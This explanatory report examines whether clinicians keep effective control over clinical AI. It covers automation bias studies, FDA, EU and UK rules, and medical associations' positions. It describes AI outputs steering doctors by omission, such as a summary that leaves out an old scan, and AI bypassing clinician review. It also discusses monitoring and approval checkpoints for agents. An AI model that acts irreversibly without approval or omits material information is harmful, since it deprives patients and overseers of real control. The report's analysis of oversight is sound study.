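# Human oversight of clinical AI and whether clinicians still make the final decision

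## What it means to keep a clinician in the loop

Human oversight of clinical AI means that a doctor, nurse or other clinician checks what an AI system produces about a patient and takes responsibility for what happens next. Hospitals use these systems to sort patients by urgency, summarise records, list possible diagnoses and draft orders. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, as Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinician in the loop*. The hope is that clinicians will catch the AI's mistakes. This can work only if their judgement still affects what happens to the patient, and in a busy hospital it may not.

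### From drug warnings to AI agents

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care. It is much older than current AI. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes the simple programs in many ECG machines that print an interpretation next to the tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and the rules in electronic records that trigger warnings about drug interactions. Engineers wrote those rules by hand. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from many past cases, which makes them more accurate at some tasks and much harder to explain.

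Most hospital equipment, such as a laboratory analyser, gives clinicians results to interpret. AI decision support also offers an interpretation, such as a suggested diagnosis or a risk estimate. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) argues that these interpretations enter the clinician's deliberation directly. He therefore wants researchers to test the clinician and the system together, since a model's accuracy alone does not show how well a doctor reasons with it.

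A large language model (LLM) is an AI model, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and writes in ordinary language. In a hospital, it might draft a letter or summarize a long record. An AI agent also carries out steps itself, such as ordering a test or sending a message. An AI system is autonomous if its output takes effect without a clinician approving the individual case. A simple risk score that reorders a waiting list with nobody checking is therefore autonomous, while an agent that fills in an order form and then waits for a signature is not. People often confuse agents with autonomous AI.

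A human in the loop must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the AI as it acts by itself, and can step in. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, apply this distinction to hospitals. In their on-the-loop arrangement, the software starts an action, and staff later review the cases it flagged as uncertain or a selection of the rest. The difference is mostly timing. A reviewer in the loop can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, whereas a reviewer on the loop has to find it in time to correct it. Full automation goes further than either arrangement, and staff see only the cases that meet criteria set in advance.

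Real systems fall at many points between these types. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) describes a scale from level 0, with no AI, to level 5, with no human involvement. At level 1, the AI makes recommendations and people make every decision. By level 4, the AI does the work under minor supervision.

The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* describes the concept of a "human in the loop" as "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and splits it into four loops: designing the software, using it at the point of care, approving it for use, and monitoring it after deployment. A doctor on a night shift takes part only in the point-of-care loop. Other people chose the product and its alert threshold, probably months earlier. Yet the law article *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that much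 of the checking falls to whoever is in the room with the patient.

### A patient with chest pain

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), used chest pain as an example of care that nobody would leave to a machine, asking in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether people would really want an LLM to treat them for it in an emergency room. It is a good example, though AI may already be involved at several points in such a visit while a doctor remains in charge.

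A hypothetical 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. A nurse measures his pulse and blood pressure and notes his symptoms, and from those entries a program computes a risk score that is used to order the queue. His score is low, and he waits two hours. Hospitals often develop such scores locally and use them without regulation, according to Toro-Tobon and colleagues. The nurse is "in the loop" if she looks at the score and then assigns his place herself, and "on the loop" if the software orders the queue and she glances over it between patients.

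An LLM condenses eleven years of a patient's notes into one paragraph for the doctor who will see him. The paragraph covers his blood pressure tablets and smoking but omits a scan from six years ago, on which a radiologist noted a slightly widened aorta, the main artery leading out of the heart.

In a scenario adapted from Holm and colleagues, a junior doctor examines a patient, collects the ECG and blood results and, as her department's guideline requires, consults an AI system that she believes is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76% likelihood of condition A, 13% for condition B, and 11% for eight less likely conditions combined. Condition A fits the symptoms well enough, so she settles on it and starts treatment. But the patient has condition E, one of the eight, for which that treatment is very risky.

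Suppose a doctor is deciding whether a patient is having a heart attack or has a tear in the wall of the aorta. Doctors treat heart attacks with drugs that hinder clotting, and those drugs can kill someone whose aorta has torn. By the time the doctor decides, an AI agent has drafted the order for the drugs, which she reads through and signs.

The last point is outside the hospital, where the man's insurer has to decide whether his policy covers the admission. Software may make that decision or prepare it. In June 2026, the AMA's delegates adopted policies stating that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, in both bedside care and insurance.

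### Who decided?

Formal authority is the recognised right and duty to make the final decision. The junior doctor had it over the man's diagnosis and treatment, and her name is on the order. Formal authority differs from effective control, which a clinician has when a different judgement on their part would have led to a different decision. We can test for effective control by imagining that the doctor had held a different opinion and asking whether anything would have changed for the patient.

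The clinician could not have shortened the patient's two hours in the queue, because she had not yet met him. Her opinion counts with the insurer only if somebody there reads it. Her control over the order is harder to judge. She would have refused to sign it and sent him for a scan if she had concluded that his aorta was torn, but that required her to form her own judgement. If she took 76% as the answer and looked no further, she had the power to stop the order but no independent view on whether to do so. Holm and colleagues make much the same point about their junior doctor. They say she made the decision in one sense, but her working conditions set her up to make the error, because she had little time and the department had told her to trust the system. They add that overruling the system might feel to her like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone.

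*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four necessary conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to change what happens; epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see when a change is needed; self-control; and fitting intentions, meaning essentially that they want to do the job properly. In the chest-pain case, the doctor's intentions are fine, but her epistemic access is poor because the old scan never reached her, and she has no causal power over the queue. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a list aimed at hospitals, which adds another requirement, time to assess the output.

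Clinicians may not notice when they have lost control of a decision. In the interview study *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, almost all the physicians said that final responsibility should stay with them, and they wanted to be able to overrule the software at any time. Yet the researchers concluded that these physicians cared more about feeling in charge than about whether they actually were.

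Hospital records also do not settle whether clinicians still make the final decision. A signature proves little beyond formal authority. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a doctor who accepts nearly every AI draft with hardly an edit may be receiving accurate drafts or giving them too little scrutiny, and the edit counts look the same in both cases. A disagreement between the AI and a human does not show that the human was right. The paper cites a study in which AI models extracted hospital quality measures from patient records, and human error caused nearly half of the discrepancies between the models and the human reviewers.

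### Three ways to lose control

Oversight fails most plainly when a clinician accepts an incorrect AI output that they could have rejected. This happens in ordinary practice and with old technology. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in one Swedish region whose ECGs a machine had interpreted as showing one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The machine's diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them. In 36 of those cases, the primary care physician could have overridden the diagnosis but did not, and 12 patients received anticoagulants (drugs that hinder clotting) that they should not have had. The researchers identified these cases from past patient records, so the count depends on what physicians wrote down.

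A clinician can also lose control of a decision while reasoning carefully. Steering is influence on a clinician's decision through what the AI shows or omits and how it ranks and words information, whether or not anyone intends it. In the chest-pain case, the LLM's summary left out a scan, which would have misled the doctor even if every sentence in the summary was true.

A computer's reading of a test can influence doctors in ways that are hard to see. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) describes an experiment in which 105 resident doctors read a short case and an ECG, then chose a treatment. Some saw the ECG with a false computer reading of acute ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the others saw it with no computer reading. The false reading made no significant difference to how the residents interpreted the ECG,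 but 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who did not. Checking only the residents' interpretations would have missed this influence on their treatment decisions. The study used a single ECG in a teaching session, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other cases.

In a bypass, the AI output settles a patient's care without a clinician's judgement of that case. The two hours in the queue are a bypass if the software set the order and no nurse reviewed it. So is a denial of cover that no clinician read. A bypass can also be deliberate and within the rules. Poursoltan and colleagues mention a Utah program that allows AI models to refill prescriptions. They also note that when an AI system talks directly with patients, it may not be feasible for staff to review each reply before the patient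 gets it. The patient's protection then depends on the rule for passing cases to a human. If that rule misses the man with the torn aorta, even an attentive doctor cannot help him because she does not know he is there.

### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

Research on the first of these failures began in aviation. In the 1990s, as airlines added cockpit computers that calculated routes and diagnosed faults, psychologists working with NASA studied how this affected pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. They used the term "automation bias" for errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of actively seeking and weighing information. In medicine, the term has come to mean the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when other evidence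 contradicts it.

Relying on automation produces two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, and a commission error is following an automated instruction that other evidence contradicts. Skitka, in *Automation*, measured both with 80 undergraduates on a simplified flight task. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses, with 94% accuracy. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but their gauges never would. Of the six events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

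Over all 100 events, though, the students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it. The aid made them more accurate overall but much worse at catching its failures. Any defence of clinician review has to address both effects, since a hospital adopts AI for the overall improvement and relies on its clinicians to catch the failures.

Mosier and colleagues' study of pilots also bears on formal authority. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors.

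The idea reached medicine through decision support. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found omission and commission errors when prescribers used software that issues drug warnings. Later experiments have tested how often clinicians miss an AI's mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) now describes the provider's role as shifting from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output, a "final filter". It adds that people tend to monitor automation poorly, especially when it is highly reliable.

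### Three positions

Clinicians, lawyers and AI developers draw different conclusions from this. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) argues for keeping clinicians in charge because patients will still need a physician's judgement and accountability, which technology alone cannot provide. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, regard review by individual clinicians as mostly symbolic. They would stop relying on clinicians' vigilance and shift responsibility to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the journal JAMA co-written by the former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel, argues for letting AI work alone on cognitive tasks such as diagnosis once it consistently outperforms physicians, because a human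 who steps in to correct it is then likely to make the care worse.

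## What law and official guidance require of human review

All three positions are partly about the law, because existing rules already rely on clinicians' review. In the United States, software can be exempt from regulation if clinicians can check it. The European Union puts duties on the companies that make high-risk AI systems and the hospitals that use them, and its data protection law limits decisions made without real human involvement. None of these rules specifies what share of errors a reviewer must catch.

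### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

Software for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device in the US, which puts it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support out of that category with the 21st Century Cures Act. The agency's current reading of the exemption is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January that replaced an edition of 6 January. The statute binds developers, while the guidance only tells them how the FDA is likely to apply it. Software escapes device regulation if it meets all four of these criteria:

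1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as an ECG tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
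4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

The first criterion decides many cases regardless of human review. A program that reads ECGs or marks nodules on a scan, for example, is a device even if a doctor carefully checks its output.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it uses. Developers should also explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. For each patient, the output should include relevant facts and identify missing or corrupted data. The FDA makes no exception for complex or proprietary software, though developers may find other ways to let clinicians review the basis for the software's output.

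This transparency standard is demanding. In one of the agency's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the standard because the clinician cannot see exactly which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables drove the recommendation. Developers of LLM tools would probably struggle to identify those variables, since nobody can fully trace an LLM's answer to particular inputs.

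The standard concerns the software's intended use and the information it provides, not what clinicians do with that information. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA writes that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the guidelines or studies behind the advice, but nobody has to confirm this on a ward. The agency says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. A program could therefore meet the fourth criterion even if every doctor who used it accepted its advice within seconds.

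In the chest-pain case, the junior doctor's diagnostic system used an ECG and blood results, and the FDA guidance classes software that looks for heart attacks in such findings as a device. The LLM tool that left the old scan out of its summary might avoid device regulation altogether, because the FDA lists patient data reports and summaries among the functions that can be exempt. The agency does say that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", which is the closest the guidance comes to addressing steering by omission.

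### Urgent decisions and single answers

The FDA discusses automation bias, including the errors of omission and commission that Skitka measured in her students. It reasons that urgency makes the bias worse because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion and remains a device. Examples include an alarm for sepsis or stroke and a program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a similar program that predicts long-term risk.

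The FDA used to handle urgency under the third criterion. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the January revision moved urgency to the fourth criterion without changing the overall approach, and that the FDA still has not defined "time critical". A commentary in the National Law Review pointed out that at least one passage still tied urgency to the third criterion, perhaps by oversight, and warned that "time critical" could cover many health care settings. The 29 January edition deleted a leftover reference, but several of its examples still cite both criteria.

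Keeping urgent software under regulation makes sense, but the reasoning is based on the idea that lack of time is the main danger. The Swedish ECG study gives reason to doubt that, because its uncorrected errors occurred in primary care, where a decision about anticoagulants can usually wait for a second look at the tracing.

The January guidance is also more lenient towards software that gives a single answer. Such software fails the third criterion, because the FDA regards a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction as directing the clinician's judgement. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. Its examples include a program that recommends one antibiotic and another that assigns patients with chronic back pain to one course of care. These programs are still legally devices,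 so the FDA could resume enforcement.

This leniency affects how much a program can steer a doctor. A diagnostic program may show one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the FDA gives no figure for that, so in practice the developer makes the first judgement about which possibilities a doctor need not see. The junior doctor's screen showed that other conditions were possible, whereas with a single answer she would have had to think of them unprompted. The FDA expects a professional to review, revise and finalise such outputs, but this again describes only how the program is intended to be used.

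Software outside the exemption goes through device regulation, which examines the product more closely. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995. Most took the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices, in which the developer shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This comparison does not by itself establish that clinicians notice the new product's mistakes.

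The exemption also gives limited protection against bypassing clinicians. Software that acts without a professional reading its output does not qualify, because the third and fourth criteria are both written for software whose output a professional reads. But the rule does not require hospitals to have a clinician read every output, and state laws on insurance review and AI prescribing cover other ways of bypassing clinicians.

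### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, and LLMs are the best-known kind. The FDA discusses it most fully in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026. The paper is not policy, and the FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

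Older software accepts a limited range of inputs and returns fixed outputs, so a developer can test a representative sample. The FDA's difficulty is that with generative AI the range may be too large for this to be practical, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The paper's answer begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four levels on this axis with examples. At the lowest level, the software gives information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for future heart trouble. At the second, it gives information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. At the third, it acts under a professional's supervision,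 and at the fourth, it acts alone. These actions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of orders.

The other axis is the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause. An AI system that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. A system that only provides information can also rank high. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, gives the FDA's examples of advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain and how to adjust an insulin dose.

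The paper goes further than the January guidance on steering. The FDA suggests that an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "should" or "recommend". The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that telling a patient to talk to a doctor may not make the output less directive. The agency also asks how to judge conversations that start with general information and gradually turn into instructions. It treats sending too many people to emergency care as a harm, as well as sending too few.

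Patients may be less able than professionals to spot a mistake in the output, and the FDA asks whether generalists might need more protection than specialists. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this to the fourth criterion for decision support, which also depends on the user's ability to evaluate an output. The firm adds that the two frameworks do not match exactly and that the FDA's paper does not change the existing guidance.

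The grid assumes that supervised action is less risky than autonomous action, so a developer could lower a product's rated risk by adding a supervising clinician. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that harm from wrong outputs becomes more likely as oversight decreases. This is true if the clinician catches a good share of the errors, but if she signs off on nearly everything, adding her lowers the product's rated risk without making the patient safer.

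### Testing software as if it were a doctor

The FDA's second idea is to evaluate generative AI somewhat like medical trainees, first with examinations and then in supervised practice. Developers would test the finished product, because an LLM may behave differently once a company has built it into a hospital tool.

The examination stage, which the agency calls benchmarking, has ten elements, and Innolitics reproduces them:

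- **Safety:** recognising emergencies and escalating them, staying within the product's intended scope, and expressing uncertainty or deferring to a clinician when appropriate.
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering and analysing information, calculation, and communication.
- **Generalisability:** consistent answers when a question is repeated or reworded, and performance across groups of patients.
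- **Agents:** planning multi-step tasks safely, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action.

The FDA lists automation bias, under communication, among the things it wants testers to probe. A developer might therefore have to show that a product's wording does not encourage users to accept its errors, which would take evidence about users' behaviour as well as the software's accuracy. The requirement that agents stop before irreversible actions would also have given the chest-pain doctor a chance to refuse the drug order, though she might not have used it.

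Clinical confirmation would follow, and the FDA lists five approaches in rising order of rigour. A developer could run the software on past patients' data, run it in a live clinic without affecting care (which the FDA calls shadow deployment), test it with trained actors playing patients, or have clinicians judge its output on real cases. The most rigorous approach is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial. The choice would depend on risk, and the FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study.

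The choice of evaluation method matters more for oversight than the paper's ranking by rigour suggests. Shadow deployment hides the output from the clinicians providing care, so it can measure how often the software is wrong but not how often a doctor would notice. Tests on past data have the same limitation. To measure whether review works, a study has to show clinicians wrong outputs and record what they do.

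### Watching the software after release

Generative products can change after they go on sale, sometimes because another company has updated the underlying model. The FDA therefore asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring write that developers could repeat benchmark tests periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watch for declining performance as patients, data or the model change. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising, and recognises that those systems would need evaluating too.

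Sample-based review is a form of human-on-the-loop oversight. It could reveal that a tool often omits old scans from its summaries, a pattern that a single doctor on a night shift is unlikely to discover. The review would usually come too late to help the patients in the sample.

Innolitics favours the trade. It argues that a study before release tests only one version of a product on one group of patients, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could predict. The firm sells regulatory services to developers and says openly that the change would save developers money. Lenz is more doubtful. She thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, and says that in her firm's experience the FDA has been reluctant to accept such a trade for other devices, even though earlier guidance allowed it.

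Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper also does not settle which generative tools count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The firm expects formal policy to take months or years.

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two axes and asked for refinements. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best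 placed to evaluate their own tools. That request is in tension with the January guidance, which exempts a tool because the doctor can evaluate it.

Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that, in early November, the FDA was still planning to develop a policy. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

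### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's medical device rules generally require an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment, even when a doctor can check the software. The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most AI devices that need outside assessment. The Act also separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. The program that put the man with chest pain at the back of the queue could therefore be high-risk in the EU.

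Article 14 binds providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, particularly where the system gives recommendations for a human decision.

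Article 26 binds deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A hospital must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties cover working conditions that the American exemption assumes are already in place. For example, a hospital that told junior doctors never to contradict the software would struggle to claim that they had the authority to oversee it.

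The Act does less to ensure that oversight catches errors. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to be aware of automation bias, but a doctor can know about the bias and still accept a wrong diagnosis. Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each case, so it can be enough for someone to monitor the system and intervene when needed. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for medical decisions.

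These duties do not apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). A separate European Commission proposal of December 2025 would move medical devices into a part of the Act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Commission could then write comparable requirements into device law. This would make it less certain how Articles 14 and 26 will affect hospitals, even after the new dates.

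### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It binds the organisation that controls the data, such as a hospital or an insurer. The right does not apply if the decision is needed for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. These exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data, which generally require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

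Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines of 2018, European data protection authorities made clear that not all human involvement takes a decision outside the article. They call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, so an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click a button.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and the bank had made the decision. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into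 a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, dividing the process between the agency and the bank would leave a gap in people's legal protection.

The ruling comes close to a test of effective control, because it is based on how much the later human decision depends on the score. It may not carry over neatly to medicine, since it concerned credit and contracts, and no doctor examined the applicant. The closest medical parallel seems to be an insurer that nearly always follows a vendor's score when refusing cover. A nurse who almost never departs from a triage score is a harder case, partly because a court would have to decide whether a two-hour wait is a significant enough effect. The "draws strongly" test is also awkward for good software, because it does not distinguish deference from following a score that is usually right.

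Article 22 does not protect a patient against an error that a doctor overlooks after a real examination. Its wording may change because the Commission proposed a revision in November 2025, separately from the amendment to the AI Act.

### The British test and the World Health Organization

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a token reviewer is not enough. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was produced by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The provisions came into force in February 2026, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

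The Act relaxed the rules for many automated decisions. Organisations may now make these decisions if they inform people and allow them to contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act kept tighter limits for health data, so a hospital would still have good reason to show that its clinicians were meaningfully involved. However, the Act does not specify how much review time or how many overrides would prove this.

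The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot bind hospitals or developers. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) makes human autonomy the first of six principles, so that people stay in control of health systems and medical decisions. It also proposes "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians help identify the points where an algorithm needs human supervision, during development and in use. In later guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images and other data as well as text, WHO warns that automation bias can lead professionals to overlook errors or improperly hand difficult choices to a model. These recommendations cover more than a clinician's final sign-off, but they leave governments and hospitals to work out the checks.

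The rules protect more against AI bypassing clinicians than against AI steering their decisions. To prevent missed errors, they mostly do little more than give the clinician a fair chance to notice them.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status, December 2026 | Missed errors | Steering | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US decision-support exemption | Developers | In force | Clinicians must be able to review the basis; no check that they do | Slight: advice on disclosure and omissions | Software with no professional reader cannot use it |
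| FDA discussion paper | Nobody | Ideas for comment | Would include automation bias in testing | Would rate directive outputs as riskier | Would rate autonomous action as riskiest |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Tools, training and authority to override | Indirect: awareness of over-reliance | Oversight, but not approval of each case |
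| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations controlling the data | In force | No | Partly, if a decision draws strongly on a score | Yes, for significant decisions, with exceptions |
| UK data protection law | Organisations controlling the data | In force | No | Partly, through the test of meaningful involvement | Yes, with tighter limits for health data |
| WHO guidance | Nobody | Advice | Warns of automation bias | General principle of human control | Recommends points of human supervision |

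## The case for leaving the final decision with clinicians

The main medical associations want a clinician to make the final decision partly because a second judgement may catch mistakes, though neither they nor the law specifies what share of errors a reviewer must catch. Their other reasons are that clinicians know things about patients that never reach the software, that treatment depends on what the patient wants, and that someone has to answer for the outcome.

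The associations differ over how much they would leave to AI. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, is the strictest. It wants a licensed physician to review "all AI outputs before they shape clinical care" and to keep final authority over them (WMA, 2025). Read literally, that would include the score that put the man with chest pain at the back of the queue. But in the same statement, the WMA accepts that AI may work independently on "specific, well-defined tasks" under human accountability, without listing those tasks.

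The American College of Physicians (ACP), which has 163,000 members, is clearer about exceptions. It wanted AI to complement clinicians' decisions, not replace them (ACP, 2024), and later announced a further paper on ethics (ACP, 2026). That paper would allow autonomous AI only rarely, for simple, low-risk decisions, and always with a way to bring in a clinician, according to epocrates' summary, *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026).

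The objective of the framework that the AMA published with the non-profit Digital Medicine Society in August 2026 "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Physicians would still weigh competing risks and fit decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. They would also help decide which tasks can safely pass to other staff, patients or technology.

Among those who make this case, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School concede the most to AI. In an Annals of Internal Medicine commentary, quoted at length in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing from written cases. But they defend the doctor's role in management, which means choosing the tests, treatment and follow-up that suit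 a particular patient.

### Knowledge that never reaches the record

A clinician sees and hears things that nobody enters into the program. A man with chest pain might tell the doctor that the pain ripped through to his back, which would suggest a problem with his aorta. A program that works from his ECG and blood results would not have that information. Parsons and Rodman add that trials and guidelines mostly reflect the populations that researchers studied, while real patients often have several illnesses at once, or social circumstances that the trials did not cover.

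If an AI became more accurate than any doctor, whether this argument still held would depend on what the accuracy figure measured. A system could beat every doctor at diagnosing from records and still lack a fact that would change the diagnosis. That gap will narrow as systems draw on recordings of consultations and on their own interviews with patients. The software may also have information that the doctor lacks, such as the eleven years of notes she had no time to read. Even when the doctor has the missing fact, entering it into the system might help the patient as much as giving the doctor the final say.

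### What the patient wants

If the man's aorta has torn close to the heart, the usual treatment is emergency surgery, which carries a substantial risk of death. Most people would accept that risk, but a man already dying of cancer might not, and a more accurate diagnosis would not determine which choice is right for him. Parsons and Rodman write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine".

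This argument would hold even if the AI were perfectly accurate, because the choice depends on what the patient is willing to risk as well as on facts such as whether the aorta has torn and how often the operation succeeds. But the argument supports giving authority to the patient more than to the doctor, whose role is to explain the options and help him choose. It also gives little reason to leave diagnosis to humans, because the patient's wishes don't affect whether his aorta has torn.

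An LLM can explain options and ask about goals too. But the ACP argues, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), that AI cannot appreciate a patient's values over time or form a therapeutic alliance. Researchers could partly test the claim about values by comparing how well patients understand their choices, and how often they regret them, after talking to a doctor or to an AI. The ACP has a stronger argument when it cites a survey in which nearly 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI in their care. Even an accurate AI cannot satisfy a patient who wants a person to help him decide. The WMA would let patients refuse AI and ask for a human-only assessment where feasible.

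### A second judgement

The argument that clinicians catch the AI's errors weakens most as the AI improves. Suppose an AI makes 100 wrong diagnoses in 1,000 patients, and a reviewing doctor corrects half of them. Her review reduces the total number of errors as long as she wrongly overturns fewer than 50 of the 900 correct diagnoses, or one in 18. If the AI improves to 10 wrong diagnoses in 1,000 and she still corrects half, she must overturn fewer than 5 of the 990 correct ones, or about one in 200. These figures are invented and treat every error as equally harmful, but they show why the reviewer must be more discerning when the AI is better. Only experiments can show whether real clinicians are discerning enough, and the JAMA essay predicts that they will not be.

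Clinicians' skills may also decline as they rely on the software. The ACP calls this deskilling and treats it as an ethical problem, because patients come to harm when physicians can no longer catch the AI's errors. The WMA asks health care organisations to provide simulation-based refreshers and regular practice, so that clinicians can override the software or do essential tasks without it. Hospitals therefore have to pay to keep clinicians' judgement as a safeguard.

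### Someone who answers for the outcome

Parsons and Rodman base their case mainly on accountability, which they define as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". They argue that a clinician who must answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose". A clinician who also expects to see the patient again will consider which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly.

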